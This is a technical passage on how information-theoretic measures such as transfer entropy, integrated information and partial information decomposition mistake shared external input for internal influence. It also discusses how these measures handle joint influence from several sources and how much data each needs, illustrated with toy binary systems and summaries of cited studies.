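An analyst can choose between mechanisms that fit the same recording by finding a state where they predict different outcomes and observing what the system does there. For the copying and inverting pairs, it is enough to set both units to 0 and watch one step. For the full and partial copiers, the analyst can repeatedly make X and Y differ. If Z ever takes Y's value, it is not a full copier. If Z takes X's value ten times in a row, it is almost certainly not a partial copier, which would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so.

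More data from the same two states would not help tell the mechanisms apart. An analyst who can't set the variables may be able to start the system in a new state, or wait for a disturbance to put it there. Knowledge of the mechanism can also separate the candidates. For example, if a wiring diagram shows no connection between X and Y, the copying pair is impossible.

Whether the question is worth settling depends on what someone plans to do with the answer. Both pairs give the same forecast as long as nobody intervenes. But if someone holds Y at 0, X goes to 0 and stays there in the copying pair, while X keeps alternating in the inverting pair.

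## How external input is mistaken for internal influence

The copying and inverting pairs fit the same recording because they never visit the states in which they would behave differently. Unrecorded external input can also make different mechanisms fit the same recording, even in a system that visits every state.

Suppose an outside source emits fair random bits, and each bit reaches unit X after one step and unit Y after two. Nothing connects X to Y, but Y always takes the value X had one step before. Y's own past doesn't help predict its next value, so the transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit, the maximum for a binary unit. If an experimenter sets X, Y still repeats the outside bits, so the information flow from X to Y is zero.

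The recording would be identical if the outside bits went only to X and Y copied X:

| Measure from X to Y (bits) | Y copies X | Outside bits drive both |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer entropy | 1 | 1 |
| Effective information, from counted transitions | 1 | 1 |
| Effective information, from setting the units | 1 | 0 |
| Information flow | 1 | 0 |

External input that reaches two units, X and Y, at the same time can also make them appear to influence each other, provided that the input tends to keep its value over time and the units register it with errors. If a binary input keeps its value from one step to the next with probability 0.95, and each unit registers it with a 10% error rate, the transfer entropy with one step of history is about 0.07 bits in each direction. Y's present value is an unreliable reading of the input, so X's present value provides a second reading that improves the forecast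 of Y's next value.

Breathing affects both heart rate and blood pressure, so an analyst who records only those two may find that one predicts the other even if neither affects the other (Elvira, 2026, *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*).

### Recording the input

The simplest remedy is to record the input and condition on it. In the example where outside bits drive both units, this reduces the transfer entropy from X to Y to zero, but only when conditioning on the last two outside bits. The latest bit hasn't reached Y yet, so conditioning on that bit alone leaves the false value of 1 bit unchanged.

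Conditioning on the right input history can also hide real influence. If X repeats the external bits perfectly and Y copies X, the conditional transfer entropy from X to Y is zero, because X contains no information beyond the input. Detecting the influence requires times when X departs from its input. If X makes errors on 10% of steps and Y copies X, errors included, the conditional transfer entropy is 0.469 bits. If Y instead receives the external bits directly, it doesn't repeat X's errors, and the conditional transfer entropy is zero.

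Shared input also distorts the measured strength of links that do exist. *Quantifying Causal Coupling Strength* (Runge, Heitzig and colleagues, 2012) proposes a measure meant to depend only on the interaction between a link's source and target, as it would if an experimenter held every other driver fixed. To achieve this, the measure conditions on the direct causes of both. In the linear models analysed in the paper, it depends only on the coupling coefficient and the noise in the two variables, whereas transfer entropy also varies with other interactions, such as the influence of the source's past on its present. However, the method starts by inferring the causal graph from the data, so the drivers must be among the recorded variables.

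### Memory that belongs to the input

Input can also make a unit appear to influence itself. Active information storage measures this kind of influence as the mutual information between a unit's last k states and its next state. *On active information storage in input-driven systems* (Obst, Boedecker and colleagues, 2013) shows that the measure can give misleading results for units driven by external input, including those in recurrent networks.

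Obst and colleagues compare two units. One forwards its current input and stores nothing. The other stores its last output and combines it with the current input by exclusive-or, so it needs one stored bit to produce each output. They feed both units either independent fair bits or bits that repeat the previous value with probability 0.7.

With the repeating input, the forwarding unit appears to store about 0.12 bits. Its last output predicts its next one correctly 70% of the time, but only because the input is predictable. The exclusive-or unit has a memory but scores zero with one step of history. Its next output equals its last one when the input is 0 and differs when the input is 1, so the last output alone gives no information about the next.

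Obst and colleagues correct the measure by conditioning on the current input:

corrected storage = I(last k states; next state | current input)

The forwarding unit's corrected value is 0 because the current input determines its output. The exclusive-or unit's corrected value is 1 bit because both outputs are equally likely given the input alone, but the next output is certain once the last output is also known. Conditioning on the input therefore removes predictability that came from the input and adds the synergy between the input and the stored bit.

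| Unit and input | Storage, k = 1 (bits) | Storage, k = 2 or more (bits) | Corrected storage (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarding, independent bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forwarding, repeating bits | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or, independent bits | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or, repeating bits | 0 | 0.12 | 1 |

In Obst and colleagues' own examples, the uncorrected measure stays wrong however long the history, although they say that longer histories would eventually give the right values and that the difficulty is the amount of data needed. The forwarding unit's earlier outputs add no information to its last one, so its score stays at 0.12 bits. Two successive outputs of the exclusive-or unit reveal the last input, which predicts the next input 70% of the time, so its score rises to 0.12 bits and stays there. With two or more steps of history, the uncorrected measure therefore gives both units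 the same score, which reflects only the input.

The correction must use the input value that reaches the unit. If the repeating bits arrived at the forwarding unit one step late, conditioning on the current bit would still leave about 0.10 bits of apparent storage. Conditioning on the previous bit would remove it. Obst and Boedecker (2013), in *Guided Self-Organization of Input-Driven Recurrent Neural Networks*, recommend the corrected measure for describing a network independently of the data it receives. They add that measures of information transfer would need a similar correction.

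### When the system changes its surroundings

Bertschinger and colleagues proposed a measure of autonomy in *Autonomy* (2008), which Albantakis applied to evolved automata. The measure similarly conditions the information between a system's consecutive states on the history of its environment. The forwarding unit has no autonomy by this definition, because its environment determines everything it does.

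In a working-paper version, Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues explain that the definition works well when the system can't influence its environment. When the system fully controls the environment, they recommend ignoring the environment's history and using plain mutual information.

For example, suppose a unit starts at 0 or 1 with equal probability and then flips at every step, while its surroundings copy its state one step later. The unit's present state determines its next one, so the mutual information between the two across many runs is 1 bit. But the surroundings currently hold the unit's previous state, which equals its next state. Conditioning on the surroundings therefore gives an autonomy of zero, even though nothing outside the unit affects it.

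To condition on the environment, an analyst needs to have a record of it and know how much of it the system itself produced. A robot's movements change what its sensors receive, so most robots produce some, but not all, of their own input.

### Stochastic interaction

Measures of integrated information estimated from trajectories have a related problem with input that reaches several units at once. One of the earliest is stochastic interaction, which Ay proposed in 2001. For two units with next values X′ and Y′, it is

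SI = H(X′|X) + H(Y′|Y) − H(X′,Y′|X,Y)

The first two terms give the uncertainty that remains when an analyst predicts each unit using only its own present state. The last term gives the uncertainty that remains when the analyst predicts both units together from the whole present state. If the units don't influence each other and nothing outside affects them both, the two methods leave the same total uncertainty, so stochastic interaction is zero.

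If two unconnected units receive the same fair random bit at every step, each has 1 bit of uncertainty, but the pair also has only 1 bit because the units always match. Stochastic interaction is therefore 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit, even though neither unit affects the other and the present state gives no information about the next. *Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective* states more generally that this measure reduces to the correlation between units at a single time step whenever past and present are unrelated.

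Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, split stochastic interaction into two parts:

SI = whole-minus-sum information + mutual information between the units at one time step

Whole-minus-sum information is the information the whole system's present state gives about its next state, minus the sum of the information each unit's present state gives about its own next state. It is zero for the two unconnected units, so the entire bit comes from the second part.

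*A unified framework for information integration based on information geometry* (Oizumi, Tsuchiya and Amari, 2015) proposes a replacement called geometric integrated information. It is the smallest relative entropy between the actual distribution and any distribution in which each unit's next state depends only on its own present state. These distributions can still include correlations between units at the same time step, so the actual distribution for the two unconnected units is one of them, and the measure is zero.

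Mediano and colleagues compared the measures in a simulated network of two units. Each unit's next value is 0.4 times the sum of both present values, plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. The noise can represent outside input, and its correlation shows how much of that input the units share. The connections are the same in every column below:

| Measure (bits) | Noise correlation 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
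| Information the whole gives about its next state | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Stochastic interaction | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.24 |
| Geometric integrated information | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Whole-minus-sum information | 0.12 | −0.29 | −0.65 |
| Conditional transfer entropy, each direction | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

At a noise correlation of 0.9, stochastic interaction is larger than all the information that passes from one step to the next. Transfer entropy instead underestimates influence, and real connections almost disappear from the results. This happens because shared input makes the units resemble each other, so each adds little to a forecast that already uses the other.

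Only the geometric measure is unaffected, as someone measuring the strength of the connections would want. Mediano and colleagues instead argue that integrated information should fall to zero as the noise becomes perfectly correlated, since the whole is then just a collection of copies of its parts. The geometric measure does not meet this criterion, and in a network of eight units it rose slightly as the noise became more correlated.

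Allowing correlation within a time step doesn't prevent delayed external input from being mistaken for influence between units. When the outside bit reaches X before it reaches Y, X's present value predicts Y's next value, and no distribution without a link from X to Y can reproduce this dependence. Stochastic interaction and the geometric measure then both give 1 bit, even though the two units are unconnected. Oizumi and colleagues say they use "causal" in a statistical sense that needn't imply physical causation.

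### A hidden variable for the outside

Oizumi and colleagues allow any correlation between next states, wherever it comes from. Langer and Ay (2020), in *Complexity as Causal Information Integration*, object that the distributions this permits don't correspond to a causal graph in general, which makes the measure hard to interpret causally. (They also use the name "geometric integrated information" for a different measure.)

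They add a hidden variable W that stands for a common outside influence, and allow each unit's next state to depend only on its own present state and on W:

p(present, next) = p(present) Σ p(w) Π p(next state of unit | its present state, w)

The sum runs over the values of W and the product over the units. The measure is the smallest relative entropy between the actual distribution and any distribution of this form, where W can take as many values as needed. It is zero if a common outside influence could account for the recording to any desired accuracy without any connections between units. For the two units that receive the same bit, W is that bit.

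Langer and Ay tested whether modeling external input as a hidden variable, W, differs from allowing all correlations. They generated 500 random systems in which one unit's next state directly affected the other's within the same step, which the measure of Oizumi and colleagues permits. A hidden variable could not reproduce these systems. Their average relative entropy from the closest match stayed near 0.15 whether W had 2 values or 300.

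A measure that allows for a hidden variable can also attribute real influence between units to that variable. Suppose two units start with independent fair bits, and both then take the exclusive-or of the two. There is no outside input, and each unit's next state depends on the other's present state. Stochastic interaction is 2 bits, but Langer and Ay's measure is only 1 bit, because the hidden variable W can account for the two units always matching afterwards.

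Researchers disagree about whether 2 bits is too many. Oizumi and colleagues hold that integrated information shouldn't exceed the information that the whole present state gives about the next state, which is 1 bit here. Langer and Ay accept that limit for their own measure, but they also regard stochastic interaction as a reasonable measure of the connections when there is no outside influence. In the exclusive-or example, the two groups disagree about whether a bit that reaches two units counts once or twice.

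If W is recorded, Langer and Ay replace their measure with a sum of conditional mutual informations, one for each unit:

Σ I(next state of unit; present states of the other units | its own present state, W)

The value with a recorded W is never smaller than the value with a hidden W, so the hidden version gives a lower limit on internal influence. The recorded version was later applied to simulated two-wheeled robots.

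The lower limit depends on W being independent of the system's present state. Input that persists or arrives at different times breaks this assumption because the present state already contains traces of that input. In the delayed example, Langer and Ay's measure gives the same false value of 1 bit as the other measures.

### Modelling an input with a history

State-space models can represent delayed or persistent input. They describe how hidden variables evolve over time and how those variables produce the recorded signals. In the physiological example, breathing is a hidden variable that influences heart rate and blood pressure.

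Elvira explains why fitting such a model doesn't necessarily reveal the right arrows. In a linear model, an analyst can combine the hidden variables into a new set that has different arrows but gives exactly the same probabilities for the recorded signals. This ambiguity disappears if the analyst knows how the hidden variables produce the recordings and has enough signals to distinguish them, which takes at least one signal per hidden variable. With two recordings and three hidden variables, as in the physiological example, the analyst needs further knowledge, such as which connections are physically impossible.

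Preferring models with few arrows doesn't supply that knowledge, because it only helps to choose among models that fit equally well. In the delayed example, it could easily lead to the wrong choice, because a model in which Y copies X fits every recording as well as the true explanation and is simpler, with one arrow and no hidden source.

Elvira mentions two algorithms, tsFCI and LPCMCI, that can mark a link as possibly due to a hidden common cause without trying to reconstruct that cause. In the delayed example, this is better than reporting an arrow from X to Y, because the recording is compatible with both a hidden common cause and an influence of X on Y.

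Hidden input is easier to detect when it affects many recorded variables at once. *LUCID* (Fesanghary, 2026) compares the correlations among all the series with those expected from unrelated random series. If a few common factors seem to drive most of the variation, the method reduces their contribution before looking for links, and it then recovers only links within a single time step.

On simulated data with many kinds of hidden driver, LUCID scored 0.60 for recovering directed links with the right delay, compared with 0.41 for the best existing method. The score averages the share of reported links that are real and the share of real links found, with 1 for perfect recovery. The improvement is large, but 0.60 still means many false or missing links, even on simulated data. The approach also can't rule out that a widespread common factor comes from inside the system, such as from one unit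 that drives many others.

### Breaking the link by intervention

Intervention requires no record or model of the input. In the delayed example, an experimenter can overwrite X with fresh random bits and check whether Y still matches X's previous value. Y will always match if it copies X, but only half the time if the outside bits drive both units.

The experimenter must choose X's values independently of the input. If a robot's operator set a unit to 1 whenever a light came on, and the light also affected other units, the light would still be a common driver. Switching off the input isn't a good alternative, because in the delayed example X would stop varying and the transfer entropy would be zero whether or not Y copies X.

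Even after intervening, an experimenter can mistake shared input for internal influence by calculating the wrong measure. If two unconnected units receive the same random bit at every step, setting their present states at random doesn't stop their next states from matching, so stochastic interaction is still 1 bit. The experimenter has to compare how each unit responds to different settings of the other, which would show no effect.

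*Towards a robust approach to infer causality in molecular systems* (Del Tatto, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the difference between recordings and interventions in two simulated models. Each has three variables, X, Y and Z, that fluctuate randomly but tend to settle in a few stable regions. X distinguishes three of these regions and Y only two. In recordings of just X and Y, the stable regions look identical in both models.

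In the first model, Z has the same distribution in all three regions. In the second, there is a fourth region that can be identified from Z but not from X, and the system rarely enters or leaves it. Del Tatto and colleagues left Z out of the recordings and calculated transfer entropy between X and Y. In both models, transfer entropy was mainly from X to Y and lasted for a long time, which suggested a lasting influence of X on Y.

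They then set X to two widely separated values, let the system run, and compared the resulting distributions of Y. The difference lasted for a long time in the first model, as the transfer entropy had suggested, but faded much sooner in the second. There, X affected Y briefly, and the longer association came from Z. Setting Z confirmed this, because it had a long-term effect on X and Y in the second model but none in the first.

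The paper began with a simulation of a real molecule, the amino acid tryptophan in water, where transfer entropy was also mainly in one direction between certain pairs of variables. Del Tatto and colleagues did not test those links by intervention. Some of the variables are angles that depend on the positions of the same atoms, so it may be impossible to set one without changing another, even in a simulation with access to every atom. The researchers suggest either recording enough variables to include any common drivers or finding ways to intervene on one variable at a time.

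## Whether joint influence can be credited to one source

Intervention can show that two sources both affect a target without showing how much of the effect belongs to each. For example, a hallway light with a switch at each end may be on when the switches are in different positions and off when they match. Flipping either switch always changes the light, but someone who sees only one switch can't tell whether the light is on.

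When either of two switches can toggle a light, the light's state is the exclusive-or of the switch positions. In *Information Flows?*, Ryan James, Nix Barnett and James Crutchfield use two systems with this logic to argue that transfer entropy credits single sources with influence that belongs to a combination. They count information as coming from a source only if its cause lies entirely in that source's past.

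### Two exclusive-or examples

In one example, X is a new fair random bit at every step, and each value of Y is the exclusive-or of the values of X and Y one step earlier. Neither X's past nor Y's past alone gives any information about Y's next value, but together they determine it. Transfer entropy measures the information X's past adds about Y's next value once Y's past is known, so it assigns the whole bit to X.

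An observer who learned X's past first would instead get the whole bit from Y's past. Obst and colleagues' corrected storage measure takes the variables in this order. Their exclusive-or unit is the same system with X as its input, and they credited the bit to the unit's own memory. The two measures therefore attribute the same bit to different sources, and nothing in the system makes either attribution more correct.

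In the second example, X and Y are separate fair random bits, and a third unit, Z, takes their exclusive-or at the next step. Transfer entropy to Z is zero from both X and Y, so it misses their influence. Conditional transfer entropy, which conditions on the other input, gives 1 bit from each. The total is 2 bits, although Z has an entropy of only 1 bit.

A network diagram based on transfer entropy would show three unconnected units. One based on conditional transfer entropy would show two separate arrows, as if each input affected Z by itself. James, Barnett and Crutchfield suggest using a hypergraph, in which a single link can start from a set of units. How much this matters for recurrent networks depends on how often they evolve logic that combines inputs in this way.

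### What conditioning removes and adds

James, Barnett and Crutchfield trace the problem to a belief that conditioning on a variable subtracts its influence. They explain the mistake with partial information decomposition, a framework that Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010. It divides the information that two sources give about a target T into four parts:

I(X₁,X₂;T) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

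R is redundant information, which an observer can get from either source. U₁ is unique information, which X₁ gives and X₂ doesn't, and U₂ is the reverse. S is synergistic information, which requires both sources. For X₁, it follows that

I(X₁;T) = R + U₁

I(X₁;T|X₂) = U₁ + S

Conditioning on X₂ therefore removes the redundant part and adds the synergistic part. If the two parts are the same size, the values with and without conditioning are equal, so comparing them reveals neither part.

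Transfer entropy is a conditional mutual information, so it equals the unique information in the source's past plus the synergy between the source's past and the target's. In the noisy copy unit, all 0.531 bits are unique to X, so the objection doesn't apply. In the exclusive-or examples, all of the transfer entropy is synergy. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) shows this by elimination. Neither input gives any information alone, so none of the one bit can be redundant or unique, and all of it must be synergistic.

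### Why there is no agreed formula

Joint influence can rarely be divided among sources by elimination. With two sources, an analyst can measure the information from each source and from both together, which gives three equations for four unknowns: the information unique to each source, the redundant information R that both carry, and the synergistic information S available only from the two together. The equations determine the difference S − R but neither S nor R. With three sources there are 18 unknowns and seven equations, and with four there are 166 unknowns and 15 equations.

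Calculating the parts therefore requires a separate definition of one of them. A common choice sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two sources' mutual informations with the target. This compares only the amounts of information, so it can count different information as redundant. For example, if the target consists of two independent fair bits and each source reveals a different one, the definition gives 1 bit of redundancy.

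In *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) prove that no definition of this decomposition can have all three of the following properties, which ordinary mutual information has. The first is that the parts are never negative. The second is that relabelling the values does not change the parts. The third is that the parts obey a chain rule, under which the redundancy about a pair of facts equals the redundancy about the first fact plus the redundancy about the second once the first is known.

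The exclusive-or is enough to show the conflict. Suppose Ann knows a fair bit A, Bob knows an independent fair bit B, and the target consists of the value of A and whether A and B match.

- Start with the value of A. Only Ann knows it. Once it is public, only Bob knows whether the bits match. The redundancy is 0 + 0 = 0 bits.
- Start with whether the bits match. Neither of them knows. Once it is public, both can work out A. The redundancy is 0 + 1 = 1 bit.

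Reordering the same two facts only relabels them, so the answers should agree. No definition can have all three properties, and Matthias and colleagues report no consensus on which are essential.

Synergy also can't simply be added across targets. *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) points out that the synergistic parts for all of a system's variables can sum to more than the system's total entropy. If three bits are each the exclusive-or of the other two, every pair gives 1 bit of synergy about the third, for a total of 3 bits of synergy in a system with 2 bits of entropy.

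### A measure based on secret keys

James and Crutchfield later proposed their own way to isolate what comes from the source alone, in *Modes of Information Flow* (James, Masante Ayala and colleagues, 2018). In their thought experiment, one person sees X's past, another sees Y's present, and an eavesdropper sees Y's past. Information counts as "intrinsic" to the link from X to Y if the first two could use it to agree on a key that stays secret from the eavesdropper.

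That quantity is hard to compute, so they use an upper limit, which is the smallest conditional mutual information between X's past and Y's present that can be obtained by blurring the record of Y's past. Blurring it completely leaves ordinary mutual information, which is zero in the first exclusive-or example. The intrinsic part is therefore zero, and the whole bit of transfer entropy counts as synergistic.

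They applied the measure to the daily rises and falls of the S&P 500 share index and 252 of its stocks from 2000 to 2008. The index had a statistically significant intrinsic influence on 80 stocks, and no stock had one on the index. Synergy was significant for only five stocks, always in the direction of the index, though a small excess in that direction also appeared across the stocks as a group. In these data, then, most of the transfer that was detectable for single stocks didn't depend on a combination. (The word "influence" here means prediction, since nobody intervened in the market.)

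The intrinsic measure produces more false positives than transfer entropy from the same amount of data. James and colleagues therefore recommend using transfer entropy to test whether a link exists and the intrinsic measure to estimate its size.

### Testing the conjecture about intervention

*Information Flows?* conjectures that Ay and Polani's interventional measure has the same fault, but doesn't work out an example. The second system provides a simple test of this conjecture.

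If X is set and Y is left free, Y is still a fair random bit, so Z is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of X, and the information flow from X to Z is zero. With Y held fixed, X determines Z completely, as in the diamond, and the flow is 1 bit. The flow from Y to Z is likewise zero when X is left free and 1 bit when X is held fixed.

| Influence on Z (bits) | Each input | Both inputs together |
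|---|---|---|
| Transfer entropy | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional transfer entropy | 1 | 1 |
| Information flow, other input free | 0 | 1 |
| Information flow, other input fixed | 1 | 1 |
| Causal strength | 1 | 1 |

The conjecture is correct about the numerical values. Nothing drives the sources, as in the noisy copy unit, so the interventional values must match the observational ones.

I don't think this makes the interventional values wrong. A flow of 1 bit from X to Z with Y fixed means that someone who controls X has complete control of Z as long as Y doesn't change. The same is true of Y when X is fixed, just as two people at opposite ends of a hallway can each control the light while the other leaves their switch alone. The two flows shouldn't be added together. Intervention establishes that both inputs are causes, but it doesn't divide the bit between them.

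Ay's newer measure doesn't divide joint influence between the inputs either. An exclusive-or responds to a change in either input, so the method has no values to group together. It assigns zero to whichever input comes first and 1 bit to the second.

Jansma (2025), in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, argues that any decomposition of causes must start from interventions. The method measures how far an intervention can move the target's average value and takes the smaller of two single-input effects as their redundant part. For an exclusive-or whose inputs are each 1 with probability p, setting one input can change the average by |1 − 2p|, and setting both can change it by 1.

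When the two inputs to an XOR gate are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, the single-input effect is zero and the influence is entirely synergistic. If each input is 1 only a tenth of the time, the single-input effect is 0.8, because the other input is usually 0 and setting one input to 1 then turns the output on. Jansma's method now counts 0.8 as redundant and 0.2 as synergistic, although the gate hasn't changed. So even when experimenters can intervene freely, how joint an influence appears depends on how often the other inputs are 1.

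### Taking the terms in sequence

Lizier and Prokopenko had already described a way of using transfer entropy that avoids counting anything twice. The analyst starts with the information in the target's own past and adds the sources one at a time, conditioning each on everything that came before. For a target without noise and with two sources,

H(next Z) = I(Z's past; next Z) + T(X→Z) + T(Y→Z | X)

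In the second example, this is 1 = 0 + 0 + 1. Taking Y before X credits the bit to X instead of Y, but the total is still 1. The 2 bits come from adding two terms, each calculated with the other source already known, and no single ordering contains both terms.

On this account, the measure is meant to include the effect of context, and Lizier and Prokopenko recommend reporting its value both with and without conditioning on the other sources. For exclusive-or, the value rises from 0 without conditioning to 1 with it, and a rise like this indicates synergy between the sources.

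The cellular automaton rule 54 shows why someone might want a measure of influence to include synergy between a source and the target's past. A cell's neighbours determine whether it flips, so they help to predict its next value only when its present value is also known. A measure that excluded this synergy would miss much of the signalling between cells.

This reply accounts for the total influence but not for each source's share of it. Lizier and Prokopenko call the order of the sources arbitrary, so a source's term in the sum isn't a property of that source. The remaining disagreement is mostly about terminology. James, Barnett and Crutchfield accept that transfer entropy measures how much knowing one series reduces uncertainty about another, and object only to the claim that the information moved from one series to the other.

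### Links from sets of sources

If the credit can't be divided among sources, an analyst can assign it to them as a set. In *Towards Definition of Higher Order Causality in Complex Systems*, Kořenek, Sanda and Hlinka (2024) link a set of sources to a target only if the set provides information about the target no matter which other sources the analyst conditions on, including none. The strength of the link is the smallest amount of information the set provides across those choices. When the target is the exclusive-or of two fair bits, the strength is zero for each input and 1 bit for the pair.

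One test used a detailed simulation of a human cortical neuron, part of which spikes strongly when one of two inputs is active but not when both are. Over 100 simulated seconds, neither input alone gave significant information about the spiking, but the two together gave 0.46 bits.

Under this definition, whether a source gets its own link can depend on how often the other input is 1. If Y is 1 on 80% of steps instead of half of them, X gets its own 0.28-bit link to Z, and Y still gets none. The gate is the same, and changing either input still changes the output, so the absence of a single-source link is not evidence that the source has no effect.

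### Decomposing effective information

Yang and colleagues avoid this dependence on natural frequencies by decomposing effective information, which weights all source states equally. Setting the sources at random also makes them independent of each other. Yang and colleagues argue that this removes redundancy, so the unique part of each source is simply its own effective information, and the synergy is what remains:

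synergy = EI(all sources → target) − Σ EI(source → target), summed over the sources

For discrete systems, this synergy is provably never negative. It doesn't depend on the order of the sources, and it requires far fewer terms than a full partial information decomposition.

An AND unit, which turns on only when both inputs are on, has an effective information of 0.811 bits. If one input is 0, the unit is certainly off, and if that input is 1, the unit is on half the time. Knowing one input therefore leaves half a bit of uncertainty on average, so each input alone supplies 0.311 bits. Separately, the two inputs account for 0.623 bits, and the remaining 0.189 bits are synergy. For an exclusive-or unit, each input alone supplies nothing and the synergy is 1 bit.

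In Rule 54, when all three cells vary uniformly, a cell's own state provides 0.189 bits about its next state, each neighbour alone provides none, and the synergy is 0.811 bits. A graph with only single-source arrows would leave out both neighbours, so Yang and colleagues add joint links to their graphs.

The claim that independent sources have no redundancy isn't true under every definition. Three ways of dividing the influence of the same AND unit, with fair and independent inputs, give different results:

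| Method | Unique, each input | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition of effective information (bits) | 0.311 | 0 | 0.189 |
| Redundancy as the smaller mutual information (bits) | 0 | 0.311 | 0.5 |
| Jansma's causal effects (change in average output) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Either input can keep the unit off by itself, which is a reason to call part of each input's influence redundant. But the inputs are independent, so knowing one gives no information about the other, which is a reason not to call their influence redundant. Both ideas of redundancy are reasonable, and intervening on the unit can't determine which to use.

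Yang and colleagues can't guarantee that the synergy stays above zero for continuous variables. They estimated it for a neural network trained to forecast air pollution in Hangzhou, China, and caution that the results describe the network, not the atmosphere. The network's inputs left out emissions, which can affect several monitoring stations at once.

As with effective information as a whole, uniform weights have the drawback of ignoring how often each input value occurs in normal running. If Y were always 0 in normal running, Z would copy X, but the decomposition would still give no influence from X alone and 1 bit of synergy.

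## How much data and access each family needs

The earlier examples used exact probabilities, such as the 0.9 chance that Y copies X in the noisy copy unit. For a real system, an analyst has to estimate these probabilities from a limited number of steps or trials. If there are too few, unconnected units can appear to influence each other, and a strong influence can go undetected.

### Counting combinations

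For binary data with one source state and a history length of k, each observation has k + 2 bits: the target's last k states, its next state and the source's state. Transfer entropy depends on the probability of every combination of these bits, so the analyst needs 2^(k+2) probabilities, which is 8 for k = 1 and 262,144 for k = 16.

Lizier and Prokopenko could use a history of 16 steps because every cell in their automaton follows the same rule, so observations from all the cells can be pooled. Pooling 10,000 cells over 600 steps gives about 6 million observations, or 23 per combination of values. Collecting as many from a single unit recorded once a millisecond would take 100 minutes.

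Conditioning on one more binary variable doubles the number of probabilities to estimate. In a network of 100 binary units, conditioning one link on the present states of all the other units takes 2^101 probabilities, more than 10^30. Lizier and Prokopenko suggest adding sources one at a time, always choosing the one with the most statistically significant transfer entropy given those already chosen. The count then grows only with the number of sources chosen. But this search can miss both inputs of an exclusive-or unit, because neither adds information until the other has been chosen.

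Assuming a particular form for the relationships saves far more. A linear model of 100 variables with one past step has 10,000 coefficients. *Torus Graphs for Large Scale Neural Phase Analysis* (Goffinet, Hanks and Carlson, 2026) models the phases of brain oscillations, meaning how far each has moved through its cycle. The model has 2d² parameters for d phases, so one analysis of 1,860 phases needs about 6.9 million. A version that predicts each step from earlier ones also estimates transfer entropy. The saving comes from describing only single phases and pairs, so the model can miss an influence that depends on three phases jointly.

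### How small samples create influence

Even if two fair binary units are unconnected, over 100 steps the target will by chance be 1 slightly more often after some combinations of past states than after others. Adding the source's past splits the data into smaller groups, where chance differences are larger, so the source always seems to help predict the target a little. Transfer entropy can't be negative, so these errors don't average out to zero.

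Kirkley (2025), in *Transfer entropy for finite data*, derives the approximate size of this bias when all combinations are equally likely. In bits, it is

bias ≈ C^k (C^l − 1)(C − 1) / (2N ln 2)

C is the number of values each variable can take, k and l are the numbers of past target and source states, and N is the number of observations. For binary data and one source state:

| History length k | Probabilities to estimate | Observations for a bias of 0.01 bits |
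|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 140 |
| 4 | 64 | 1,200 |
| 8 | 1,024 | 18,000 |
| 16 | 262,144 | 4.7 million |

Kirkley also simulated unrelated binary series, using three past states of each. The formula predicts a bias of 0.40 bits for 100 steps and 0.04 bits for 1,000. In the simulations, the source appeared to remove about 35% of the target's remaining uncertainty at 100 steps and 5% at 1,000.

The formula fails when there are fewer observations than combinations, and the estimate can then be too low. In 10,000 steps of the fair noisy copy unit with k = 16, most 16-step histories of Y occur at most once, so each one that occurs seems to determine the next value by itself. That leaves almost nothing for X to explain, and the estimated transfer entropy is about 0.06 bits instead of 0.531. A history that is too short can instead overstate the source's contribution, as it did for the repeating pattern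 0, 0, 1, 1.

Kirkley's remedy is to account for the length of the table of counts. When the target's values are sent to someone who already knows the source, using the source shortens the message, but the sender must first transmit a larger table showing how source and target are related. "Reduced" transfer entropy subtracts that extra length, so a negative value means that using the source makes the total transmission longer. For 100 steps of the fair noisy copy unit it is about 0.47 bits, and for two unconnected units it is usually slightly below zero.

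*Concentration of empirical entropy and transfer entropy for non-regular chains* (2026) lists many estimators but notes that there are comparatively few rigorous results on how much their estimates fluctuate in finite samples.

### Shuffled sources

Analysts usually use a surrogate test to check whether an estimate is more than chance. They scramble the source so that it can't predict the target, recompute the transfer entropy, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the scrambled versions score as high as the original, the link counts as significant at the 5% level.

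Scrambling the source has to break its link to the target without changing how the target depends on its own past. According to *JIDT* (2014), a software toolkit for these measures, shuffling the source's individual values works only if the analyst uses one past source state, because it destroys the patterns within longer histories. An analyst can instead shuffle whole source histories among the observations, swap sources between repeated trials, or rotate the source series in time if its statistics are constant.

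For large samples, a formula can replace the shuffling. *Transfer Entropy as a Log-likelihood Ratio* (Barnett, 2012) showed that estimates for unconnected series follow a chi-squared distribution. With binary data and one past state of each series, the 5% threshold is about 4.3/N bits. At 100 steps, the threshold is 0.043 bits, well below the 0.211 bits of the biased noisy copy unit.

Testing many links creates false positives even when each test is valid. Kirkley analysed hourly air quality in Hong Kong during April 2025 at 18 stations, which have 306 possible directed links between them. At the 5% level, about 15 would pass by chance if none were real.

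| Test | Links found |
|---|---|
| Shuffling, 5% level | 93 |
| Shuffling, with a stricter threshold for multiple tests | 32 |
| Reduced transfer entropy above zero | 20 |

The stricter threshold is 5% divided by 306, or 0.016%, which is too small to measure with the 1,000 shuffles used. Nobody knows the true network, so these data can't show which method is best. Dust storms that month could also have reached several stations in turn, and none of the three tests would remove the effect of a common driver like that.

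### Bins and neighbours

The simplest way to handle continuous variables is to sort their values into bins. Coarse bins can hide an influence. In the earlier example where Y's next value is the square of X plus noise, an analyst who recorded only whether X was positive or negative would find no transfer entropy. Fine bins make small samples a problem again. With ten bins per variable and one past state of each, there are 1,000 combinations, and Kirkley's formula gives a bias of 0.58 bits for 1,000 observations.

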